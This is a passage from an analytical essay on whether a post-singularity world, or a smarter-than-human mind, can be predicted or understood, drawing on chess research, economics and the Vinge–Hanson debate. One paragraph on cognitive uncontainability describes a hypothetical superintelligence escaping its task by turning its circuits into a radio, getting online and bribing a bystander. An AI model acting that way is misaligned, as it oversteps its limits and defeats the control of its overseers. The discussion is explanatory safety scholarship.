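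There have also been only two economic transitions to learn from, and forecasts of the next one depend heavily on the model. In a June 1998 message in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time. *Hyperbolic growth* treats the same history as a series of doublings that shortened from 1,000 years to 15 by 1975, followed by a slowdown. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* thought the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might be no better than a verbal argument. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, repeats Hanson's figures but doesn't rest his case on them. Hanson himself said that the magazine's opening, which says he expects the transition, was bolder than his draft, which said only that it "may" happen.

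So the forecast deserves only modest confidence, but it is still a fairly specific forecast of what would probably be the fastest economic change in history.

### When disruption does cause unpredictability

Fast growth magnifies forecasting errors. If Hanson is right that the economy will double every week to every month, it will double between 12 and 52 times in a year. An economy that doubled 52 times would be about a trillion times larger than one that doubled 12 times, though physical limits would presumably slow growth before then. At today's growth rates, a fourfold error in the doubling time would make much less difference over a year.

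Disruption can also leave forecasters without comparable past cases. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky discusses the "outside view", which means forecasting from similar cases and ignoring the details of the present one. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining how they will do it, because the task is similar each year.

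People disagree about what to compare the singularity to. Kurzweil compares it to the recent history of computer chips, and Hanson to the arrival of farming and industry. An online commenter grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky thinks this disagreement suggests that people are extrapolating across too wide a gap. He also thinks Hanson's doubling times are more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, though he admits that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious argument.

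A change can be very large and still have precedents that help people forecast it. The engineers of the Three Gorges Dam, for example, had plenty of earlier dams to learn from. A much smaller change can be harder to forecast if nothing like it has happened before.

Finally, disruption can break regularities that held only under the old arrangements. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, and their standard example is the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Many economic models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the relationship would change if a government tried to use it.

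In his model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When prices rise more than they expected, they partly mistake inflation for stronger demand and produce more:

y = yₙ + b(p − pᵉ)

Here y is output, yₙ is its normal level, p is the price level and pᵉ is the price level that sellers expected (all in logarithms). Suppose b is 0.5. If sellers expect prices to rise by 2% but prices rise by 4%, output will be about 1% above normal. But if the government keeps inflation at 4%, sellers will come to expect it and output will return to normal. b can also fall. If the general price level becomes more volatile, sellers will attribute more of any price rise to inflation and increase output less in response.

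Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Kurzweil, whom he once asked why a chart of Moore's law continued at its old pace past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied, off the cuff, that superintelligence would keep the trend going. But the trend came from human engineers, whose brains ran at a constant speed. Minds a million times faster could do all the thinking between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would still need eighteen months for the next generation of chips. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View* objected that chip designers already rely on more machine intelligence with each generation just to maintain the old pace. That is a fair point about how much progress would speed up, but it isn't a reason to expect exactly the old rate.

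Statistical relationships in an economy can survive a change in policy. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain why simple statistical models of the American economy had often stayed stable even though the Federal Reserve seemed to have changed how it set interest rates. He simulated an economy in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its rule as the Federal Reserve had, then fitted a model that ignored expectations to the results. The fitted model stayed largely stable because the policy changes were modest and only weakly affected its coefficients. This gives little reason to expect the same stability after the singularity, which would be a far larger change than a new rule for interest rates.

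Lucas still thought economists could forecast the effects of a policy if it followed a stable rule that people understood, but not the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. His followers looked for relationships that depend on "deep" features such as people's preferences and the available technology, which a change of policy does not alter. This approach is harder to apply to the singularity, since new minds may have unfamiliar preferences and will certainly have new technology.

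### More's surge

In the 1998 exchange, Max More said he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence, however fast it thinks, must wait for the results of experiments, raise money, and work with people and organisations that move at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected superintelligence to change the world gradually even if it appeared suddenly, though he accepted that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else.

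If More is right, forecasters will have time to adapt. Lucas noted that economists made good short-term forecasts by continually adjusting their models to correct for recent errors, which works as long as the economy changes slowly enough. Forecasters could probably do the same during a surge that lasted decades, but not during one that lasted weeks.

Institutions might not slow things down as much as More thought. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson expects fast machine minds to take over key decisions and push slow human committees and regulators aside. Physical delays are harder to avoid, but they don't affect everything equally. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that training a new AI model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so software might advance faster than hardware production. A slow change can also have results nobody expected. Industrialisation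 took generations, and people in 1750 had little idea where it would lead.

### Predicting that the old models will fail

Anyone who says the old models will fail is also making a forecast. Suppose a standard economic model implies that growth in 2060 will be between 1% and 5% a year. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence will have pushed growth outside that range gives the range a probability of at most 10%.

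A forecaster who knows why a model will fail can usually say more than that it will fail. Lucas could name the relationship that would break, what would break it, and in which direction the model's forecasts would be wrong. Yudkowsky expects chip progress to speed up. Someone with no such explanation can't say where the other 90% should go, but they can still be wrong about the old models failing. They would be wrong if superintelligent machines had run the economy for decades and it still doubled every 15 years.

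## Whether predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart

The best-known argument that nobody can foresee the world after the singularity depends on the premise behind the strong Event Horizon view, that predicting what a mind will do requires being at least as intelligent as it is. It doesn't depend on growth rates or a lack of precedents. In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky stated the argument using Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. According to this argument, a person must play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move.

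The argument is hard to fault for chess. If a club player could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, she could play those moves herself and be as strong as the program, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Club players aren't that strong, so none of them can predict Deep Blue's move in every position.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In 2019 Yampolskiy turned the argument into a short proof by contradiction, which means that he assumed the opposite of what he wanted to prove and tried to derive something impossible from it. In outline:

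1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Then the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability concerns only precise and consistent prediction, so to predict "accurately", the person in his proof must get every decision exactly right. If she gets only most of them right, she can make only most of the same decisions, and a less intelligent person might well manage that. At best, then, the proof shows that people will sometimes be wrong about what a superintelligence does, as they sometimes are about what a toddler will do. It puts no limit on how much better than chance their forecasts could be.

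### How much a weaker player can predict

Chess programs let researchers measure how often a weaker player chooses the same move as a stronger one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, that differed only in how many moves ahead they looked, counting each side's moves separately. The version that looked 11 moves ahead chose the same move as the stronger version that looked 15 ahead in 69% of positions. Even the version that looked one move ahead agreed with the strongest one in 45% of positions.

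If each guess has a 69% chance of being right and the guesses are independent, the chance of getting 40 moves in a row right is about one in 2.8 million. So a weaker player could predict most of a stronger player's moves and still have almost no chance of predicting a whole game.

Computer scientists have proved something similar about sequences of digits, measuring a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that a simple predictor can learn to predict some sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence might begin with a million random digits and then consist of zeros forever. Only a long program can generate it, but a predictor that always guesses zero will eventually stop making mistakes. However, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity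 must itself be very complex, even with unlimited computing power. Complexity isn't the same as intelligence, but the same difference between predicting some things and predicting everything limits Yampolskiy's proof.

Someone can predict most of a player's moves without being nearly as good as that player. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the score Stockfish would give each possible move, then had them play the move with the highest predicted score. One of the smaller networks picked Stockfish's top move in 63% of positions. The largest network predicted better, but its rating of 2299 was still 412 points below the version of Stockfish it imitated. This supports the Deep Blue argument in its strict form, because the networks would have needed to predict Stockfish's moves almost perfectly to play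 as well as it does.

### Predicting a choice without being able to make it

Yampolskiy's second claim, that anyone who can predict a decision can also make it, holds in chess because both players have the same kinds of pieces and want the same thing. It often fails elsewhere. Someone without a billion dollars might correctly predict that a machine will buy a billion dollars' worth of electricity. She might also know this because the machine's owner announced it, in which case she wouldn't need to be as smart as the machine.

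Even in chess, some strong moves are easy to predict. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every type of program they compared predicted human moves more accurately when the best move was much better than the second best. In many of these positions, the best move is an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. A beginner can predict that Kasparov will recapture his opponent's queen without being able to find the moves he is famous for.

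The third line, that someone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence must be as smart as it is, holds only if those decisions cover nearly everything. A person who could predict all of a superintelligence's chess moves would match it at chess, but she might know nothing about how it designs medicines or negotiates contracts. Her matching it at chess would not contradict the claim that it is a superintelligence, which means that it is smarter than people across nearly all intellectual work.

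Predicting well also requires knowing the particular player. Stockfish plays far better than any human, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that it chose the same move as human players only 33% to 41% of the time. Maia, a network they trained on human games, reached about 52%. When they let Maia look ahead, which normally makes a chess program stronger, its predictions became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

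More recent programs have improved on this. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that also takes the players' clocks into account. On that paper's own test set, the network beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were very short of time. Most of the 4.92-point advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the time information.

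These programs were predicting people, who are much weaker players than Stockfish, so the results don't refute the claim that predicting a smarter mind takes equal intelligence. They do show that intelligence isn't enough to predict a player well. They also fit badly with Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence between it and whoever it is predicting.

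### More time, more tools, or a copy of the program

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives a more careful version of the Deep Blue argument. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The entry adds that people who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

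A reader objected below the entry that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. This is true, but Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second. At one position a minute, without breaks, a person would need more than 30,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations. The objection still matters in principle, because it means that lack of time is the main reason people can't predict Deep Blue.

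Extra thinking time can make up for a large difference in skill. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, another program built around a neural network. When Leela played the move its network ranked first, its rating was 2292, which was 419 points below the version of Stockfish in the same tournament. With 400 rounds of look-ahead per move, the same network reached 2858, 147 points above Stockfish. A predictor with more time might therefore match a mind that would beat it given equal time, although a superintelligence would probably think faster than its predictor. Yampolskiy opens his paper with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers".

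Anyone with the same version of a chess program and the same settings can usually find out its next move by running their copy first, which is much quicker than working through the program with a pencil. This would be less useful with a superintelligence, because the copy would need the same information about the world as the original and would probably take just as long to decide. The copy would also be a second superintelligence, so if the original was dangerous, the copy would be too.

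Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves that a person who can read any machine's strategy in its code can beat that machine in at least one game. He uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The total prize grows whenever someone continues, but the player who stops gets the larger share. A person who knows when the machine would stop can therefore stop just before it. Ismail assumes that the machine has no access to the person's brain, so it can't do the same. He concludes that superhuman AI is impossible under these conditions, but only because he defines it as AI that no person can outperform in any game.

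Ismail's result illustrates how someone could outplay a smarter opponent by knowing its plans. But he assumes that this person can learn the machine's strategy from its code, which would be very hard with present-day AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre notes that AI systems consist mostly of "an enormous set of inscrutable numbers". Someone who has those numbers can run the system but can't read its plans from them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) concludes that AI systems are "inherently unpredictable", because people can't reliably determine what the systems will do to achieve their objectives.

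Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, one of the more general limits on analysing programs. These limits apply to stupid programs as well as clever ones, so they don't support the idea that intelligence makes a mind unpredictable. *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) does connect the two, proving for a simple mathematical model that any sufficiently intelligent entity must seem contradictory to an observer with limited abilities. In practical terms, the more intelligent a living thing is, the harder it is to predict with deterministic rules, though probabilistic rules may still work.

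A reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to the results of calculations it doesn't have time to finish. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what long-running programs will output. If a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, the algorithm learns to expect this without having to compute them first. If it finds no pattern in the distant digits of π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. So a reasoner that can't predict a program's exact output may still be able to narrow it down.

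### Kasparov and Mr. G

All of this concerns a mind's decisions. If the proof were about results, its second line would have to be that anyone who can predict a result can bring it about, which is plainly false. Nearly everyone can predict that Kasparov would beat a beginner, even though very few people could beat his stronger opponents for him.

Yudkowsky built his 2008 answer to the Deep Blue argument on this difference. He imagined Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't good enough to compete for the world championship. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so he can only guess either man's next move by looking for the move that seems best to him. In any given position he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it leads him to expect Kasparov to win, and he would be wrong if Mr. G won.

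Yudkowsky also gave the example of a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport through a city she doesn't know. She can't predict any of the turns, but she can be confident of arriving at the airport, even if she doesn't know where in the city they started. A thermostat is similar. Nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on next week, because that depends on the weather and open doors, but the room will probably be at 20 °C. In both cases the actions are hard to predict because they adjust to circumstances, and this adjustment is what makes the result easy to predict.

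The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, makes the point precisely. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 10⁻¹, so E = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 10⁻², so E = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99.

| Rating lead | Expected score |
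|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The formula uses only the players' ratings, which come entirely from the results of earlier games, so a statistician who didn't know how a knight moves could make these forecasts. For instance, the version of Stockfish that Ruoss and colleagues used was rated 412 points above its best imitator, so Stockfish should score about 91% against that imitator.

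A typical position has roughly 30 legal moves. If they all seem equally likely to the statistician, she has about 4.9 bits of uncertainty about the next move. But if the favourite has an 800-point rating lead and there are no draws, she has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about who will win. A larger lead would reduce that uncertainty further, but it wouldn't help her predict the moves.

The result of a chess match is predictable only when one side is much stronger. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the chess engine Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026 and its rival Leela 3444. The Elo formula gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.77, but Monroe and colleagues report that a new version of Leela has beaten it in major tournaments.

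Deep Blue is a rather poor example of a predictable winner. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* record that it beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, a score the Elo formula would predict for a lead of only 58 points. Kasparov had won their first match, in 1996, by 4 to 2, according to a reader's note under Arbital's *Deep Blue*. An informed spectator in 1997 could not have confidently predicted either the moves or the winner.

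### Unpredictable like a genius or like dice

Yudkowsky used an argument about calibration to answer the possible objection that an agent whose moves nobody can predict looks the same to an observer as a machine that picks its moves at random. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

A weak chess player can easily be well calibrated about a stronger player's moves. If there are 20 legal moves, she can give each a probability of 5%. Exactly one of the 20 will be played, so 5% is exactly right, but her forecast is useless. To do better, she needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to what happens than to what doesn't. If two people take a quiz with ten yes-or-no questions, one might be 90% sure of each answer and get nine right, while the other is 80% sure and gets eight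 right. Both are well calibrated, but the first knows more. A weak player predicting Kasparov's moves can do somewhat better than equal probabilities, for example by noticing that he is unlikely to give away his queen for nothing.

Now suppose that someone playing Deep Blue writes down her probabilities for its next move on every turn, and a computer picks a move at random using those probabilities. Arbital calls this imaginary player RandomBlue. In any position, she assigns the same probabilities to RandomBlue's next move as to Deep Blue's, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

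Suppose that on every turn she gives a total probability of 10% to moves that look terrible to her. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue will play about four of them, and most will be as terrible as they look, which helps her. If she is well calibrated, Deep Blue will also play about four. But Deep Blue plays a move only when its calculations favour that move over all the others, so she should suspect that the move is strong for a reason she missed, and that her position is worse than she thought.

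A person can make identical forecasts of every move and still make opposite forecasts of the result, because she can't calculate the result from the moves. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could multiply the probabilities along every possible game and work out how often each side wins, so the same probabilities for moves would have to give the same probabilities for results. A real person has to judge the result separately, from what she knows about how each player chooses its moves.

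A chess player facing Deep Blue is in Vingean uncertainty: she is confident that it will win, though she can't predict its moves. This is compatible with Vinge's Principle, but not with the idea that she can know nothing about a smarter agent. Yampolskiy seems to agree. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark about "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes", and notes that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win.

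### What chess supplies and the world may not

Yudkowsky's answer works only if people know what the smarter agent wants. Suppose Kasparov has taken a bribe to lose. His skill no longer makes a win likely, because he can easily lose to anyone on purpose. If there is a 10% chance that he has taken the bribe and will therefore lose, his expected score falls from 0.99 to about 0.89. It can't rise above 0.90, however strong he is.

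The programmers of a chess computer know its goal because they wrote it into the program. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people may not know a system's goal precisely, or may know it only in vague terms such as "make the world better". The goal would then be the main source of uncertainty, and learning that the system is even smarter than expected wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

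Chess also has fixed rules. Every finished game is a win, a draw or a loss, and a chess program chooses from a list of legal moves. People can therefore be certain of some things about how the program will play without being able to predict any particular move. For example, anyone who has checked the code that lists the legal moves can be sure that the program will never move a rook diagonally.

Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow from his proof. If people had a complete list of harmless actions and could restrict a superintelligence to it, they could be sure it was safe without knowing which action it would choose. Nobody has such a list for the real world, so his conclusion may still be right.

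The Elo formula also needs a record of past games, and the first superintelligence won't have one for the tasks that matter most. Some of those tasks might be impossible for any mind, just as it's impossible to beat a tic-tac-toe player who knows the basic strategy.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A chess program is uncontainable for a beginner on the board, but the beginner can be sure that it won't knock the board over. A tic-tac-toe program is containable even on the board. But a superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe might turn its own circuits into a radio, get onto the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. An opponent who knew every possible move in tic-tac-toe could still fail to predict this.

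An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people. A less capable program might search options that people wouldn't think of, and Yudkowsky suggests that most stories about AI systems surprising people are cases of this. Yampolskiy's proof can't explain these surprises because it assumes the machine is smarter.

Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can use facts that people don't know to find strategies that they wouldn't recognize as good even if they saw them. His example is a sketch of an air conditioner. People in the 11th century might have cooled a house with river water, but they wouldn't have seen from the sketch why an air conditioner would work. But if they had known that its inventor was very capable and wanted a cool house, they could have predicted that the house would be cool.

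## Whether a superhuman mind would be beyond human understanding

People in the 11th century couldn't have understood an air conditioner from a sketch, but a patient teacher could have explained it to them. Vinge thought that we couldn't understand superhuman minds even with a teacher's help.

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes the version of the argument that Vinge was using in 1997. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to that year, someone could explain to him in a day or two how the world worked. A goldfish given the same explanation "would remain permanently clueless". Vinge thought that technical progress had so far left people in Twain's position, and that the singularity would leave them in the position of the goldfish.

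This comparison tests whether someone can follow an explanation. Twain, who died in 1910, only had to make sense of 1997 once he got there, not predict it. In Vinge's older comparison, someone as bright as Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could. That comparison was about foresight, so the two support different conclusions.

Twain could also pass the test without understanding much. After two days he would know that people fly across oceans and carry telephones in their pockets, but not how a transistor works, which most people in 1997 didn't know either. If that counts as explaining our world to him, then an equally rough account from a superintelligence would count as explaining its world to us. It could at least try to give one, since it could speak our languages, whereas we have no language for addressing goldfish.

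### Faster minds and deeper minds

In 1993 Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could surpass ours. The first, weak superhumanity, is a human-level mind that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A prisoner could spend a year planning an escape while about 32 seconds passed for the masters. In a 1998 post, Vinge put uploads, human minds copied into computers, in the same class. He wrote that they would look superhuman from outside but "would not become much greater within themselves".

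A weakly superhuman mind would be hard to keep up with but not especially hard to understand. It would have human motives and worries, and people could talk with it if it slowed down.

A strongly superhuman mind would have something that human minds lack at any speed. Vinge admitted that he couldn't say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, so he argued for it by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking, "would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take just under nine hours, and the dog would presumably still not know any algebra afterward.

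Vinge did predict some features of such minds. They would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He thought this new era would be too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume "isolated, immutable minds" that exchange information slowly.

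An example helps show what he meant. Suppose a mind makes a thousand copies of itself for an afternoon's work and then merges them. It is unclear whether the merger kills 999 people, or who has to keep a promise that one of the copies made. In the 1997 interview that More reprints, Vinge expected emotions to survive but to be more complicated, "and perhaps spread across distributed identities".

These questions are hard, but our ability to ask them counts against the goldfish comparison, because a goldfish can't wonder about human life. Vinge described merging minds clearly enough for his readers to see what would be puzzling about them. The puzzles aren't entirely new, since companies also merge and split, and courts often decide which successor owes the old debts.

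### Is there a second threshold?

In the 1998 exchange, Hanson questioned the assumption that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, where no creature can understand those well above it. Researchers who study the mind describe intelligence along many dimensions. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, so they wouldn't understand a stupid person either.

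Hanson thought that one mind can understand the general nature of another if it can think abstractly and knows enough about minds. In his view, our ancestors' great step was to acquire general language. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and systems that can express only a few. Humans are already general in this sense, as any superhuman mind would be. New kinds of mind might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop those concepts or have them explained.

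In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to the Extropians list that July, Hanson (1998) had pointed out that researchers already have many concepts for describing the minds of people, animals and computers, which anyone can use to imagine "a zoo of possible minds". If the comparison with ants is right and superhuman minds will be incomprehensible, all this work has missed the concepts that matter most. Creatures that nobody can now imagine would also have to start appearing before many of the ones we can imagine.

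One way to test who is right is to ask Vinge's question about the fast dog, but about people. Human brains have hardly changed in the past thousand years, yet in that time people have worked out calculus, the germ theory of disease, evolution and the computer. Dogs learned nothing of the kind in the same period. As Hanson said, human minds seem to be open-ended in a way that dogs' minds are not.

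This doesn't prove that people can eventually understand everything. A dog doesn't notice that it can't do algebra, and we might be just as unable to notice what we can't understand. But the strong claim requires a second threshold above us, as important as the one between dogs and humans, and the comparison with animals is evidence only for the first.

Hanson also argued that no individual has to do all the understanding. He wrote in July that people are slow and have unreliable memories, but that with "enough of us and enough time" they can understand just about anything important. Engineers can understand aircraft this way. Perhaps no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, but its designers divided it into parts, so the people who worked on the wings could treat an engine as a known weight that produces a known thrust. A mind might be harder to divide. If its parts all depend on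 one another in complicated ways, a thousand specialists could each understand a fragment without the group being able to explain the whole.

### Sullivan's universal computer

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, argued more generally that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer" (Sullivan 1998). A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper could in principle do the same, so if a superhuman AI is a program, she could work through everything it does, just as she could with Deep Blue.

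In the exchange, Sullivan compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. The second has about four thousand times as much memory, but both are computers. A difference in kind, he said, would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence that anything stood above us in that way.

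Vinge replied that he didn't expect superhumans to compute effectively with infinite numbers or discover the first cause of the universe. Sullivan's argument therefore mostly refutes a claim Vinge hadn't made, that superhumans would exceed the limits of computation.

Sullivan also noticed the main difficulty. He wrote that people can play the part of a universal machine, and added, "Unless we run out of memory." Suppose a superhuman mind's memory holds a trillion characters, which would fit on an ordinary hard disk. Printed at 3,000 characters a page, they would fill about 333 million pages. Someone who read a page a minute without sleeping would need more than 600 years to read them once, before starting the calculations.

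A person who emulated a superintelligence on paper might not understand what he was doing, even with unlimited time and paper. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in written Chinese by following English rules for handling the characters. The man's answers are good, but he doesn't know a word of Chinese. Searle used this example to argue that computers don't understand anything either. Many of his critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, but they usually agree that the man doesn't. The person emulating a superintelligence would be in the same position as that man.

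To understand something, people usually need a much shorter account of it that they can keep in their heads and use to work out what would happen if conditions were different. A mathematics student can check every line of a long proof and still not see why the theorem is true. Likewise, working through a superintelligence's calculations wouldn't give people that shorter account, and some of its ideas may not have one.

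Detailed understanding might also be out of date by the time it came, as Sullivan accepted. He compared this to an old 8086 chip trying to crack encryption keys that a far faster chip generates and changes every day. He wrote that it would still be understanding. That's true, and it might be enough for a historian, but it wouldn't help anyone who had to make a decision before it came.

The argument from universal computation makes it unlikely that superhuman minds would be impossible for humans to understand in principle, but it leaves open how hard they would be to understand in practice.

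### What a butterfly can predict

The programmer Hal Finney (1998) accepted the comparison with insects, but he thought it made little sense to ask whether insects understand people, since they probably don't understand anything. He asked instead whether the model of the world built into their instincts predicts people's behaviour at that model's level of detail.

Insects do fairly well by that standard. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and since some humans try to catch butterflies, this is a successful prediction. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people for a very long time. Finney concluded that we might be like ants compared to posthumans and still predict some simple things about how they will behave.

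Finney's argument has two weaknesses. The first is that insects' instincts evolved over many generations, which weeded out the ones that failed, and people will have no such history with superhuman minds. The second is that an insect's model of human behaviour leaves out much of what matters to the insect. Finney wrote that these models capture the aspects of human behaviour "which they care about", but a butterfly that can dodge a net has no instinct to warn it when a council approves a car park on its meadow. A cockroach runs from footsteps but eats poisoned bait, which people designed by studying cockroaches. We might similarly predict a good deal about superhuman minds and miss whatever determines what happens to us.

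Still, Finney was right that people can predict things without understanding them. Sailors knew when the tide would turn long before Isaac Newton explained why. Such predictions could be useful if, as Vinge suggested in 1998, people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. Vinge also pointed out that people have relied on animals for jobs where lives were at stake, citing Lassie, the fictional collie.

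Understanding something also doesn't necessarily make it predictable, as Nielsen warned in the 1998 exchange. Geologists know why earthquakes happen but can't say on which day the next one will strike. Sullivan noted that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, but he expected that whatever happens to us could very likely be explained to us afterward. He thought Vinge was really worried about a third problem, being unable to imagine any possibilities at all. Science-fiction writers are nearly always wrong about the future, which does them no harm, but they are in trouble when they can't think of anything to write.

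Vinge's goldfish comparison, even if accurate, therefore doesn't establish the strong claim. It would show that we can't understand how a superhuman mind thinks, but we might still know what it wants and expect it to succeed, just as a beginner can expect a chess program to beat her without understanding its reasoning.

### What Vinge gave up

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but he offered some reasons for his intuition that Hanson was wrong. He then apologised that several of them relied on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, and especially on analogies with distributed systems, in which many computers work together as one. According to Sullivan, he also referred to corporations and to bacterial conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another.

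Vinge wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that a "more level-headed view" like Hanson's had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He thought the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Most of what goes on in a human mind is already unconscious, and a superhuman might differ from us mainly in having extraordinarily good "intuition". Vinge had made the same suggestion in 1997, as More shows, in the interview in which he imagined emotions spread across several identities.

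People could probably understand the conscious thoughts of a creature like that about as well as they understand each other's. They wouldn't know where its best ideas came from, but it might not know either. Sullivan thought large companies already work this way, since a chief executive with an ordinary human mind bases decisions on far more information processing than any human could do.

In 1998 Vinge was prepared to defend only the mild claim, and his reply to Nielsen gives some idea of what "qualitatively less understandable" progress could mean. Vinge recalled saying, or perhaps having a character say, that after the singularity people might achieve any goal they could state, as long as they could measure success objectively. He conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that no mind could reach. But in a world even roughly like the one he described, people could often check that a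 machine had done what they asked without being able to understand how.

On September 7, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally, "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson found it hard to object to the new wording, "qualitatively less understandable", and granted that future technology might allow styles of cognition radically different from ours.

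Hanson thought he and Vinge still disagreed about timing. He believed most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants survive and keep improving their technology for another billion years, their world could be very hard for us to imagine. Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AIs, which he thought were only decades away. Hanson complained that Vinge had given no real analysis to support this.

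On September 16 Vinge restated the mild claim and added that it left the form of the posthuman world "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson then gave up, saying "O.K. Uncle." He had hoped that Vinge's concept would be specific enough to analyse, but now Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson's summary is a little unfair, because the mild claim would be false if superhuman AIs' inventions came with explanations that any good engineer could follow, as most human inventions do. But he was right that Vinge had made the claim easier to defend by making it much weaker.

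Three days later Vinge returned to a bolder claim, writing that the coming change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)", although people who had enhanced their own minds might cope with it easily. The choice of animal matters a great deal, because a chimpanzee can often tell what a person is reaching for or whether he is angry. If we stood to superhumans as chimpanzees stand to us, we would understand quite a lot about what they were doing.

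Vinge still held this intuition after the exchange. In a 2008 interview that David Orban later published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. He again used the example of a goldfish, which could not have understood what the two of them were doing that afternoon.

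## Whether runaway growth and new knowledge put the future out of reach

The future could be unforeseeable even if superhuman minds were easy to understand. Growth could become infinitely fast, tiny causes could have enormous effects, or the outcome could depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. Computer scientists have also proved that no general method can answer certain questions about what programs will do. None of these arguments depends on the premise that predicting a mind takes equal intelligence, so the flaws in Yampolskiy's proof don't affect them.

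### Growth that reaches infinity

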